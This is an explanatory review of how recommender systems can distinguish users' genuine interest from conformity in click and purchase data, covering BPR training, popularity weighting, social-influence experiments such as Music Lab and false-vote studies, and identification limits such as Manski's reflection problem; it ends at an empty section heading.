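# Separating Genuine Preference from Conformity in Behavioural Feedback Used to Train AI Systems

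## What does a click reveal about what a person wants?

Recommender systems are programs that choose and rank products, films, songs or posts for each user. Most of them treat past clicks, views and purchases as signs of what people like and use them to predict what each person will choose next. But people choose things partly because others have chosen them, and the record of a choice does not include the reason. Researchers have therefore tried to separate interest from conformity in behavioural data. Interest is the part of a choice that comes from the match between a person's own taste and the item's characteristics, and conformity is the part that comes from knowing or sensing that others chose the item.

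Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling User Interest and Conformity for Recommendation with Causal Embedding*, use the example of a bicycle to show that people can buy the same thing for different reasons. A sports enthusiast buys a best-selling model for its tyre size or speed, while an office worker buys it only because the sales figure beside it is high. The shop's log records only that each customer bought the bicycle. Unless their other purchases distinguish the two customers, a system trained on the log will recommend the same things to both, and will probably serve one of them badly.

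### From purchases to scores

Entries like these are implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that a platform reads as a sign of preference without asking for an opinion. Star ratings, by contrast, are explicit feedback. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) point out in *BPR* that implicit feedback is far easier to collect because web servers log page visits anyway. It is usually stored in a user-item matrix, with one row per user, one column per item, and a 1 wherever the user chose the item. Most cells stay empty, and an empty cell is ambiguous because the user may dislike the item, want it later, or never have come across it.

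Matrix factorisation estimates the values of the empty cells. It gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, called a vector, and scores a user-item pair by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives a typical length of 20 to 100 numbers. One number in a film's vector might track how far the film leans towards comedy or drama, and the matching number in a user's vector might track how much the user cares about that. Nobody sets these meanings in advance; training finds the numbers that best reproduce the data.

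Rendle and colleagues supplied a widely used training target, Bayesian Personalised Ranking (BPR). It works on triples: a user, an item the user chose, and a negative item, which the user did not choose. BPR assumes that the user prefers the chosen item, and converts the gap between the two scores into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The loss for one triple, which training tries to make small, is

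loss = −log σ(score of chosen item − score of negative item)

Suppose a user has the vector (1.0, 0.5), the bicycle she bought has (1.2, 0.8), and a bicycle she did not buy has (0.6, 0.4). The scores are 1.6 and 0.8, the gap is 0.8, and the sigmoid of 0.8 is about 0.69. The model estimates a 69% chance that she prefers the bicycle she bought, which gives a loss of 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.17. Training adjusts the vectors slightly after each triple to widen the gap in favour of the chosen item.

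The formula doesn't depend on why she bought the bicycle. The sports enthusiast and the office worker each contribute triples with the best-seller as the chosen item, and in both cases the loss falls when the best-seller's score rises. Best-sellers are the chosen item in far more triples than obscure items are, so training pushes their scores up many more times. The derivation of BPR also assumes that all users act independently of one another, which is false when users conform. Plain behavioural learning means training a model to predict behaviour in this way and then treating its predictions as preferences.

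### What can produce a click

People buy things for their quality as well as out of interest. A sound bicycle at a fair price appeals to nearly anyone who needs one, regardless of how well it sells. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2023), in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, expect uneven sales in most markets because some products are better, cheaper or more heavily advertised, and some songs and films suit a wider audience.

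Conformity is harder to define. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) defines conformity bias as people's tendency to behave like others in a group, even against their own judgement. This definition may be too strict for the bicycle example, because the office worker may have no judgement about bicycles to go against.

Before any of this can operate, the person has to see the item. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, build their model of clicks on exposure:

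probability of a click = probability of exposure × probability of relevance

Relevance here means that the item suits the user. If an item suits 20% of users and is shown to half of them, 10% of all users click on it. If another suits 80% but is shown to only one in ten of them, 8% click, so a ranking by clicks puts the worse match first. According to Chen and colleagues, exposure depends on earlier recommendations, the user's own searches, friends, location and popularity. But multiplying exposure by relevance doesn't account for conformity because, as Zheng and colleagues object, users still follow the crowd after they see an item. Under the exposure model, the office worker saw the bicycle and bought it, so it was relevant to them, and the sales figure's influence on the purchase is ignored.

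Position on the page also makes clicks harder to interpret, because it affects both what people notice and how they judge it. Chen and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which people looked at the first few results and seldom went further down. People also trust the ranking, so they think better of a high-placed item than they otherwise would. If a shop ranks its bicycles by sales, that trust is hard to tell from conformity, because the buyer is following other buyers' choices without seeing a sales figure.

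In a field experiment on the film site MovieLens, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022, *The Economics of Recommender Systems*) found that recommendations raised viewing by more than exposure alone could explain. They randomised which films each user was recommended and asked users what they expected of films they had not yet seen. The recommendations also changed users' beliefs about the films, and those beliefs helped to explain what users went on to watch.

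Several of these causes concentrate interactions on the same few items, and the resulting skew in the data is called popularity bias. Klimashevskaia and colleagues reviewed 123 papers and found no single definition, and many authors use the term for a system's tendency to recommend popular items more often than their popularity warrants. The skew in the data is the sense relevant to separating interest from conformity. It is a property of items, since an item's popularity is a count of recorded interactions and is the same for everybody, while conformity is a property of one person's choice. A bicycle can sell well because it is good, even if hardly any buyers look at the sales figure, and someone can buy an obscure one because three friends ride it. A method that removes everything correlated with popularity will therefore remove some of the evidence of quality, and will miss conformity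 to a small group of friends.

People also conform for different reasons, two of which the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished in 1955. In informational conformity, people want to be right and treat others' choices as evidence, while in normative conformity they want approval. *To Switch or Not To Switch* (2011), a study of social influence in recommender systems, takes up this distinction. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports that acting in public, evaluation by others and personal relationships all strengthen normative conformity. It also finds that few experiments on matters of opinion vary these factors separately.

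Why a person follows the crowd affects whether a system should discount their choice. An office worker who buys a popular bicycle because ten thousand buyers would have noticed a weak frame is using sales as evidence of quality, and may be happy with the bicycle. One who buys it to match colleagues may care little for the bicycle itself. It is far from obvious that a recommender should discount the first purchase, and the log does not record the buyer's reason.

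### The feedback loop

Recommendations change the data that the next model learns from. Chen and colleagues describe a cycle in which users' actions produce data, a model learns from it, and the model's recommendations influence what users do next. If a bicycle sells well early on, the model scores it highly, more people see it, some of them buy it, and the next round of training starts with a higher sales count. Conformity can speed this up because shoppers also see the growing sales figure on the page, but exposure alone would keep the cycle going.

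Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated this feedback loop using about a million film ratings from 6,040 MovieLens users. In each of 20 rounds, an algorithm recommended films, simulated users accepted some of them, and the accepted films were added to the data. The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three algorithms tested, and appeared to rise fastest under BPR. The simulated users accepted films according to their place in the list rather than any taste of their own, so the result is better evidence that the loop favours popular films than of how strong the effect is likely to be.

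In a more recent simulation, *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) let each simulated user either follow a recommendation or choose alone, and retrained the recommender every month for two simulated years. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all sales. On Amazon purchase data, using whichever of eight algorithms concentrated sales most, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. On listening data from the music service Last.fm, the change was mild. Even the 0.71 partly reflects other people's choices, because the simulation drew 40% of the items available to a user choosing alone from the most popular items overall.

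There is less evidence from field experiments. Klimashevskaia and colleagues report a large test at a North American retailer in which a recommender increased sales of niche items, increased sales of popular items more, and reduced the overall diversity of sales. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reviews field experiments and finds that results elsewhere depend heavily on the algorithm's design. Where the feedback loop operates, an item's popularity partly reflects what earlier systems showed people.

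### Weighting by inverse popularity

The simplest correction is to make each interaction with a popular item count for less in training. It descends from inverse propensity weighting, a technique of causal inference that Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought to recommendation. They imagine horror lovers who would give every horror film five stars and every romance one star, and romance lovers who would do the reverse. People mostly rate what they like, so the one-star ratings hardly ever reach the data, and a model that gets them badly wrong can look better than a model that gets them right. The remedy is to divide the error on each observed rating by its propensity, the probability of observing that rating at all:

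estimated error = (1 / number of user-item pairs) × sum over observed pairs of (error / propensity)

A rating with a 50% chance of appearing counts twice, and one with a 5% chance counts twenty times because it also stands in for nineteen similar ratings that went unrecorded. If these probabilities, called propensities, are correct, the estimate is right on average. But a few rare ratings with very large weights can change it substantially, so Saito and colleagues set a minimum value for the propensities.

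Behavioural logs rarely include known propensities, so researchers often estimate them from popularity. Some earlier methods used the number of ratings per item, according to *Bilateral Self-unbiased Learning from Biased Implicit Feedback* (2022). Saito and colleagues divide an item's interactions by those of the most popular item and take the square root. If a shop's best-selling bicycle has 10,000 sales, it gets a propensity of 1, and a bicycle with 100 sales gets 0.1. Each sale of the second bicycle then counts ten times as much as a sale of the first.

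That formula accounts for the item but not the user. It gives the sports enthusiast's purchase and the office worker's the same weight of 1, although the first is good evidence of taste and the second is weak evidence. This is Zheng and colleagues' main complaint against popularity corrections. They argue that conformity differs between people and even within one person, who may follow the crowd on unfamiliar kinds of product and ignore it on familiar ones. Saito and colleagues may have seen a symptom of this problem in their own results. Their method performed worse than an older one on rarely played songs when each user received a single recommendation, and they suspected the cause was their propensity estimates, which were the same for every user.

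The second mismatch is theoretical. Propensities correct for which choices get into the data, but conformity distorts the judgement behind the choice, as Chen and colleagues stress. Even a complete record of every user's verdict on every item would still contain that distortion. Inverse-popularity weighting may weaken the crowd's influence on the model overall, but it provides no way to decide whose purchases to discount.

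### What "better aligned" means

Comparing two models requires a score for their rankings. Suppose a shop shows a customer a list of five items. Three items in the catalogue would suit her, and two of them appear in the list, in first and fourth place. Precision@5 is the share of listed items that are relevant, here 2/5. Recall@5 is the share of relevant items that made the list, here 2/3. NDCG@5 also accounts for order. Each relevant item in the list adds 1/log₂(rank + 1) to the total, which is 1 for first place and 0.43 for fourth. Dividing the total of 1.43 by 2.13, the total for a perfect list, gives 0.67.

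All three scores depend on what counts as relevant. Saito and colleagues define two versions of the same ranking metric, one using the probability that the user clicks on an item and the other using the probability that the item suits the user. They argue that only the second measures an improvement for the user. A model can do well on the first by correctly predicting that the office worker will buy whatever sells well. So one model is better aligned than another if its ranking agrees more closely with a measure of preference other than the behaviour in its training data.

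Saito and colleagues used people's star ratings of randomly selected songs as that outside measure, and counted four stars or more as relevant. Random selection removes the influence of popularity on which songs people rated, but the ratings may still reflect conformity. Chen and colleagues note that people who see that others have rated an item highly tend to raise their own low ratings so as not to seem harsh.

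## How far do people's choices follow the crowd?

A purchase log is a poor guide to how strongly people conform, because a bicycle that keeps selling well may sell because it is good. Experiments can separate influence from quality by randomly assigning people to groups that see different information about other people's choices. The groups have similar tastes on average and face the same items, so a difference in what they choose must come from what they saw.

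### Music Lab

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. On a website called Music Lab, 14,341 visitors, most of them young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors picked a song from a menu, rated it from one to five stars while it played, and then decided whether to download it. A random fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site split the rest at random into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero.

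The eight worlds work like reruns of the same history, so if a song's success depended only on its quality, it would do about equally well in all of them.

The team ran the experiment twice with different menus. The first was a grid that showed each visitor the songs in a different random order. The second was a single column, sorted by downloads for people who saw download counts and shuffled for those who did not. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that, in the grid, people who saw the counts had about a 20% chance of playing the most downloaded song and about a 7% chance of playing a song of average popularity. In the sorted column, the chances were almost 50% for the top song and about 5% for one in the middle. Among people who saw no counts, the chance of playing a song did not depend on its rank.

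Downloads also became more concentrated. The Gini coefficient ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the eight worlds with the shuffled grid, and from 0.45 to 0.56 with the sorted column. It was 0.19 among people in the second experiment who saw no counts.

The same song could also end up with very different counts in different worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. A download count therefore reflects both a song's merit and the chance of who arrived first and what they picked. A real market runs only once, so its records do not show how much of a count is due to chance, and Salganik and Watts leave that question open.

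Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted version with 2,930 older and more international participants. The correlation between the two groups' song preferences was only 0.37, but the new group followed the counts in much the same way, and downloads were about as concentrated. Outcomes varied less between worlds. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because the older participants each played twice as many songs, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed.

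### Taste or attention?

The counts clearly changed what people played. Music Lab also offers some evidence on whether they changed what people liked, because visitors decided whether to download a song only after they had started listening to it. In the shuffled grid, people who saw counts downloaded 30% of the songs they played, compared with 29% for people who did not. In the sorted column, the figures were 40% and 38%, and the average ratings were 3.31 and 3.22 stars. The gap was wider in the older group, where people downloaded 19% with counts and 14% without, and the average ratings were 2.70 and 2.55 stars.

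Even these gaps may overstate the change in taste. The counts led people to play popular songs, which were better on average, so people would have downloaded more of what they played even if the counts hadn't affected their opinions. In Music Lab, the crowd mainly influenced which songs people tried.

People often play a song because of its count, so a model trained on total plays or downloads learns from many choices made out of conformity. The share of plays that end in a download reflects the crowd's influence much less, because it measures what people do once they can hear the song.

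Page position can't explain the results in the shuffled grid, because no song had a better place on average than any other. It could help explain the results in the sorted column, where the top song had both the highest count and the best place on the page. No group saw a sorted list without counts, so the jump from 20% to almost 50% reflects the combined effect of position and a more prominent count.

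### A false first vote

Votes differ from plays because people usually cast them to express a judgement. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested whether earlier votes affect later ones on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. According to MIT News, over five months they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive a false up-vote as soon as they appeared, a false down-vote, or no false vote, as a control.

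The first reader to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up than the first reader of a control comment. Taylor (2013), in a *Science* paper on social influence bias, reports that the effect lasted and raised the final score by 25% on average. False down-votes had no lasting effect because some readers also voted the comment down, while others voted it up as if to correct an injustice, and the two reactions cancelled out.

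A comment's position on the page cannot explain the gain, because the site ordered comments by time alone, as Glenski and Weninger (2016) point out in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*. But a false up-vote might also change who votes. If it mainly encouraged habitual up-voters to take part, scores would rise although nobody had changed their mind. Taylor and his co-authors could check this because they observed the same users repeatedly. They found that the false votes drew more people into voting, but saw little sign that these were a different type of person. The proportion of up-votes also changed within some groups of users, and Taylor concludes that changes of opinion account for at least part of the effect. "Opinion" here means the opinion that people expressed by voting, and a reader might vote with the majority while privately thinking no better of the comment.

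Muchnik and colleagues found the upward effect for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those on economics, IT, general news or humour. The influence also varied with whether the comment was by a friend or an enemy of the reader.

### False votes on Reddit

An experiment on Reddit, a much larger news and discussion site, gave a different result for down-votes. In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015) used a program that picked the newest post every two minutes and randomly assigned it an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. The program cast each vote after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later it recorded the post's score (up-votes minus down-votes), and the researchers subtracted their own vote. The experiment covered 93,019 posts, and Glenski and Weninger later reported a parallel experiment on 96,486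 comments.

| Items | Final score after a false up-vote | Final score after a false down-vote | Order on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment | 25% higher | No lasting change | By time |
| Reddit posts | 11% higher | 5% lower | By score |
| Reddit comments | No clear change | 37% lower | By score |

The last column suggests one reason for the difference. On Reddit, a down-vote lowers a comment's score and can also push it further down the page, and the site shows only the top 200 comments by default. Readers who would have corrected an unfair down-vote may never see the comment. This explanation is plausible but untested, and Glenski and colleagues say the reason is unclear. Another difference between the sites is that users of Muchnik and colleagues' site could mark one another as friends, while Reddit users mostly deal with strangers. Whatever the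 reason, the Reddit figures measure the combined effect of a visible vote and a change of position.

The effect was also uneven across posts. A few Reddit posts collect thousands of votes and most collect almost none. The typical (median) post finished with a score of 2 with or without a false up-vote, and 1 after a false down-vote. But posts with a false up-vote were 24.6% more likely than control posts to reach a score of 2,000. The average gain of 11% therefore comes from a small number of posts with very high scores. Glenski and colleagues found clear differences between the group averages only after excluding the top 1% of posts.

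The effect varied across Reddit's thousands of forums. Among the top 500, 22% showed a statistically significant effect of false up-votes and about as many showed one for false down-votes, but only 5.4% showed both. At the usual threshold, about 5% of forums would show an effect by chance, so the influence is probably real in many of the forums that showed one. In the other forums, the effect was absent or too small to detect.

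### Experiments where people download or pay

People know little in advance about songs by unknown bands or comments on a news site, and they lose almost nothing by misjudging them. Field experiments with other goods help to show how much these two conditions affect whether people follow the crowd.

In an early experiment, Ward Hanson and Daniel Putler randomly increased the download counters of some software programs. Glenski and colleagues report that users became significantly more likely to download the programs whose counters had risen most. Salganik and Watts went further in a later music experiment by inverting the true popularity ranking of the songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

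The popularity of films that people pay to watch was harder to distort. In *Culling the Herd*, Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and colleagues (2016) manipulated the number of "likes" displayed beside films and found that more likes could increase sales. But later viewers' own likes corrected both the false promotions and the false demotions, so the effect did not keep growing. The researchers tentatively suggest that buyers already knew a good deal about these widely advertised films and so needed other people's opinions less. If they are right, popularity should distort behaviour most for obscure items, for which a recommender also has the least data.

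### Stack Exchange: influence without an experiment

Most researchers cannot plant false votes on a live platform, so they work with ordinary logs. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) uses logs from Stack Exchange, a network of sites where users ask questions, answer them, and vote on the answers. Answers that get many early votes also get many later ones, partly because early votes influence later voters and partly because good answers appeal to both groups.

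They separate the two with an instrumental variable, which shifts the suspected cause (here, early votes) and has no other connection with the outcome (later votes). They used the timing of each answer, meaning how long after the question it appeared and whether it was the first answer, the second and so on. Suppose two people write equally good answers, one ten minutes after the question and the other two hours after it. The quicker answer has more time to gather early votes. If it also gains more votes from people who arrive much later, its head start is the likely reason.

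The calculation has two stages. The first predicts each answer's early votes from its timing and its author's reputation, and does the same for its position on the page. The second uses those predictions in place of the real figures:

later votes = a + b × predicted early votes + c × predicted position + d × author's reputation

The predictions contain only the part of early success that comes from timing and reputation. An excellent answer that won many early votes on merit gets the same prediction as a mediocre one with the same timing and an equally reputable author. So b estimates the influence of early votes with quality taken out, and c does the same for position. Dev and colleagues compared these estimates with those from an ordinary regression, which uses the actual early votes and positions and so mixes their influence with that of quality. In the results below, "early" votes are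 the first 5% cast on the answers to a question. A larger number means a stronger effect, but the votes and position columns are on different scales.

| Site | Early votes, ordinary regression | Early votes, with instrument | Position, ordinary regression | Position, with instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English language | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
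| Super User (computing) | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

On all three sites, the ordinary regression's estimate of the influence of early votes was about twice the estimate from the instrument. If the instrument is valid, roughly half of the apparent herding in the logs has another cause, most obviously quality. A method that treated the whole correlation between past and future popularity as conformity would therefore remove about twice as much as it should.

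Dev and colleagues also conclude that ordinary regression understates the effect of position. The direction of that effect is harder to check than its size. The paper's worked example gives the top answer position 1, so a positive estimate would mean that answers lower on the page gained more votes, unless the researchers reversed the scale for the regression.

The instrument is valid only if timing affects later votes solely through early votes and position. No test can show this, and there are reasons to doubt it. Experts may answer faster than beginners, and the researchers acknowledge that an author's reputation is an imperfect measure of expertise. Someone who answers late can read the earlier answers and improve on them. An answer that appears after the early period has no early votes and also less time to gather later ones, so timing also affects later votes directly. The study is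 good evidence that the raw correlation exaggerates social influence, but its estimates are less secure than those from a randomised experiment.

Dev and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tad Hogg and Kristina Lerman that directly compared the effects of social signals and position. The signals affected an item's popularity about half as much as its position or its content did. A model that attributes all the excess success of top-ranked items to conformity will therefore mistake much of the effect of position for conformity.

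### What the sizes mean for training data

A platform can't reliably discount its popular items using a single number for the strength of conformity, because that strength can vary with how the items are displayed. Music Lab found this with the same 48 songs. In the shuffled grid, people played the top song about three times as often as an average one, and in the sorted column about ten times as often as a middling one. A platform that applied the grid's factor of three to the sorted column would still credit the top song with more than three times its fair share of plays.

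The type of feedback matters as much as the display. In Music Lab, visible counts had a large effect on clicks (plays) but changed star ratings by at most 0.15 stars. The news-site, Reddit and Stack Exchange results concern votes, and the effect of a single false vote on an item's final score ranged from no change to a change of more than a third. The film experiment concerns purchases. A correction estimated from clicks does not obviously apply to ratings, even when both come from the same website.

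Influence also changes as an item collects feedback. On the English-language site, Dev and colleagues' estimate for early votes fell from 0.44 to 0.29 when they counted the first 30% of votes as early instead of the first 5%, and they conclude that the first few votes do most to skew the rest. Fujisaki and Yang (2026), in *Hijacking online reviews*, find a similar pattern in a simulation where one malicious reviewer gives the best of 50 items the lowest possible rating and the worst item the highest. The reviewer did the most damage when the items had few honest reviews beforehand. The simulated users always rated honestly and followed the crowd only in choosing which items to rate, so popularity can distort a site's average ratings even if it never changes anyone's opinion. Fujisaki and Yang assumed the strength of influence, so their results don't show how strong this effect is on real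 sites.

Social influence can also push people away from the crowd. Many readers in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment countered a false down-vote with an up-vote. Fujisaki and Yang cite research by Jonah Berger and Chip Heath in which consumers avoided products that had become associated with people unlike themselves. When such a customer buys a best-seller, the purchase is stronger evidence of interest than it would be from other customers, so discounting it would be a mistake.

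These differences between people are the hardest to correct for. All the experiments compare groups, so they estimate only the average effect of a display. Each Music Lab visitor took part only once, and the typical visitor played a single song, which is far too little to tell whether that person was following the counts. A shop that wants to discount the office worker's bicycle purchase as conformity and keep the sports enthusiast's as a real preference needs to know how far each customer followed the crowd, but it usually has only a log of behaviour recorded without randomisation.

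## Can interest and conformity be told apart from behaviour alone?

A log of behaviour does not contain enough information to separate interest from conformity. Any method that separates them also relies on an assumption or another source of information, and its results are only as reliable as that assumption or source.

Zheng and colleagues treat a customer's score for an item as a sum:

score = interest + conformity

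Customers choose high-scoring items more often, so an analyst can estimate the scores from the log. But the log contains nothing about the two parts and, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, infinitely many pairs of numbers have the same sum. Suppose a customer's score is 5 for a hit and 3 for a niche item. Here are two ways to split those scores:

| Explanation of the hit's score | Hit (interest + conformity) | Niche item (interest + conformity) | Item with more interest |
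|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly conformity | 1 + 4 | 3 + 0 | Niche item |
| Mostly interest | 4 + 1 | 3 + 0 | Hit |

Under BPR, the score gap of 2 means an 88% chance that the customer picks the hit over the niche item, whichever split is true, so both splits fit the log equally well. More clicks would not help tell them apart, because they would only make the estimate of the gap more precise. Yet a shop that ranks by interest would put the niche item first under one split and the hit first under the other.

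Both splits satisfy the reasonable assumption that the hit attracts more conformity than the niche item, so that assumption doesn't determine which split is correct. The customer is more interested in the niche item if the difference in conformity is above 2, and in the hit if it is below 2. The data and assumptions fix the gap between the scores to a single value, but they don't fix the gap in interest, which is therefore not identifiable in the statistical sense.

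Giving interest and conformity separate vectors does not remove the ambiguity. A two-branch model takes the dot product of a customer's and an item's interest vectors, does the same with their conformity vectors, and adds the results. This is the same calculation as ordinary matrix factorisation with one longer vector for each customer and item. If the interest and conformity vectors have the same number of dimensions, an analyst could swap them for every customer and item without changing any prediction, but what was labelled interest would now be labelled conformity.

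### The reflection problem

Economists met the same difficulty when they tried to measure peer influence. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, asked whether data on behaviour can reveal how far people's choices depend on what their group does. His simplest model is

expected behaviour = β × group's average behaviour + effect of the person's own characteristics

where β is the strength of conformity. The trouble is that the group's average consists of its members' behaviour, so each helps to explain the other. Suppose the members of a cycling club all have the same tastes, and 60% of them buy a certain helmet. If β is 0, taste accounts for all 60 percentage points. If β is 0.5, conformity contributes half of 60, which is 30, and taste contributes the other 30. If β is 0.75, the contributions are 45 and 15. The club's purchases fit all three values.

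Manski called this the reflection problem and, in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), compared it to watching a person and their mirror image move together. However long they watched, an observer who knew nothing about optics or human behaviour could not tell whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or both respond to something else.

In the linear model, β is identifiable only if people's characteristics are moderately related to the group they belong to. In the cycling club, membership determines taste completely, so their effects can't be separated. At the other extreme, if taste has nothing to do with membership, all groups behave the same way on average, so everyone is exposed to the same average behaviour. A shop has a similar problem if all customers see the same sales figure for a given bicycle at any one time, because the figure's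 influence looks just like the bicycle's general quality. Comparing different bicycles doesn't solve this unless the shop can measure quality separately, because better bicycles tend to sell more.

The analyst also has to know which group people follow. Manski shows that the analyst cannot infer this from behaviour alone, and points out that people can't follow a group whose behaviour they don't know. The office worker might have looked at the sales figure, at colleagues' bicycles or at neither. Cohen-Cole (2004) argues that the reflection problem can be solved when people respond to several groups at once, but an analyst would still need to know which groups.

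Friendship complicates this further because people tend to befriend others like themselves (homophily). If three friends ride the same obscure bicycle and a fourth then buys one, she may be copying them, or they may all be friends because they like the same kind of cycling. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) proves that when unrecorded traits affect both friendships and behaviour, observational data cannot separate these explanations without strong assumptions.

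They also show that conformity can be mistaken for interest. In their simulations, simple imitation produced a substantial correlation between people's lasting traits and their choices, even though the traits had no effect on what anyone liked. So if a fashion spreads among keen cyclists, a recommender may learn it as part of their taste. A method that looks for conformity only in overall popularity would count the fashion as interest.

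### Why a better algorithm is not enough

In machine learning, disentanglement means learning a separate representation of each factor behind the data, such as the shape, size and colour of an object in a picture. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that an algorithm given only the data cannot do this without assumptions about both the model and the data.

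If you plot two independent, bell-shaped factors against each other, the points form a round cloud. If you then turn the axes by 45 degrees, the cloud looks the same, but each new axis mixes both factors. Locatello and colleagues show that infinitely many such mixings exist for any set of independent factors with a smooth enough distribution (one with a density). One model can therefore separate the factors perfectly while another mixes them completely, and both can generate exactly the same data.

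They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods designed to disentangle factors. The random starting point and the tuning settings seemed to affect success more than the choice of method did. The researchers also could not pick out the good models without labels for the true factors. For a shop, such labels would be records of why each customer bought each item, which the log lacks.

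The theorem does not rule out two-branch recommenders, because they usually receive extra information, such as each item's popularity. Locatello and colleagues also stress that real data may have a structure that suitable assumptions can exploit. But if a two-branch model does recover interest, it is because of the extra information and the assumptions about it, not the two branches alone.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour is not necessarily the right one. Their work concerns how AI systems could learn what people want. They describe behaviour as the joint product of a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases). Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function if the planner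 is chosen to fit. The simplest combinations include absurd ones, such as a person who wants exactly what they do and always succeeds. Another combination, in which the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and always acts against it, is about as simple as the sensible explanation.

The simplest explanation is that the office worker just likes best-selling bicycles. Whether to treat that as a preference or as a distortion of one is partly a question of values, and Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions needed to settle such questions normative. A shop makes a normative assumption when it decides to give less weight to purchases by people who use sales figures as evidence of quality.

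### What can break the tie

Several kinds of information can help to choose between the two splits of the hit's score. Each comes with an assumption of its own.

| Information | What an analyst has to assume |
|---|---|
| Popularity as a stand-in for conformity | Popularity is related to choices only through conformity |
| The timing of choices | Nothing else that affects choices changes along with popularity |
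| Random exposure | People judge the items without being influenced by their popularity |
| Counts hidden or shown at random | People who see no count do not know what is popular |
| An instrument | It changes popularity and affects choices in no other way |
| People's own statements | People know why they chose something and report it honestly |

Popularity is the easiest option because every log contains it. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023), a survey, explains that interest cannot be estimated directly from clicks, but an item's popularity gives an estimate of conformity towards it. But popularity also reflects quality. In the example, the hit's popularity adds little information, since both splits already give it more conformity. A customer's choice of the niche item over the hit would be more informative, and Zheng and colleagues' method, DICE, relies on such choices.

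Timing may help separate interest from conformity because a crowd has to form before anyone can follow it, and a later method called TIDE uses the time of each interaction. But if a helmet sells well in March and better in April, the cause may be its growing popularity or the start of the cycling season. Manski warns that using timing requires assuming how quickly influence travels, and that studies have assumed anything from no delay to a whole generation with little evidence. In Shalizi and Thomas's analysis, putting events in order doesn't separate influence from shared taste, because a friend's earlier purchase still carries information about that taste. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls homophily and shared surroundings nearly ubiquitous problems, and warns that controlling for homophily generally takes extremely rich data.

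Random exposure addresses the risk that a model mistakes exposure for taste, which is a different problem from conformity. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) also describes this risk. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) sets out two conditions for recovering a ranking from incomplete comparisons. Every pair of items must have some chance of selection, and the answer someone would give must not affect whether it is recorded. Randomisation can guarantee the first condition, but a customer who sees a random bicycle with its sales figure beside it can still copy other buyers.

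A shop can test conformity more directly by hiding its sales figures from a random half of its customers. Suppose all of them are like the customer in the example, who chooses the hit over the niche item 88% of the time when the figures are visible. If customers who can't see the figures choose the hit 73% of the time, the gap between the scores has fallen from 2 to 1, as expected if the hit's score is mostly interest. If they choose it 12% of the time, the gap is −2 and the score is mostly conformity. Real customers differ, so the experiment would measure an average effect. To learn how much one customer conforms, the shop would have to repeatedly show and hide the figures for that person.

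The estimate can be useful without being exact. In his lecture, Manski recommends partial identification, which means finding a range that must contain the true value. If an experiment shows that conformity adds between 0.5 and 1.5 points to the hit and nothing to the niche item, interest in the hit lies between 3.5 and 4.5. The whole range is above the niche item's 3, so the shop can rank the hit first.

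Instrumental variables can replace an experiment, as the timing of answers did in the Stack Exchange study. Manski is sceptical of them in general. He recalls that economists first welcomed them for the related problem of estimating cause and effect without experiments, then realised that they replaced one suspect assumption with others no less suspect.

The remaining option is to ask people, although the form of the question matters. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) studies surveys in which anonymous people must choose one of two options. An even split looks the same whether everyone answers at random, two camps firmly disagree, or nobody has a preference and the form forces them to pick. Asking the same person twice reveals the camps, because their members repeat their answers, and letting people abstain reveals those who have no preference.

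Neither change would detect conformity, since someone who always follows the crowd will also give the same answer twice. To detect it, a survey would have to ask about reasons or collect judgements from people who haven't seen what others chose. Manski considers evidence from behaviour alone too weak to support strong conclusions about social influence, and thinks experiments and people's own statements must remain important.

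### Separating relevance from position

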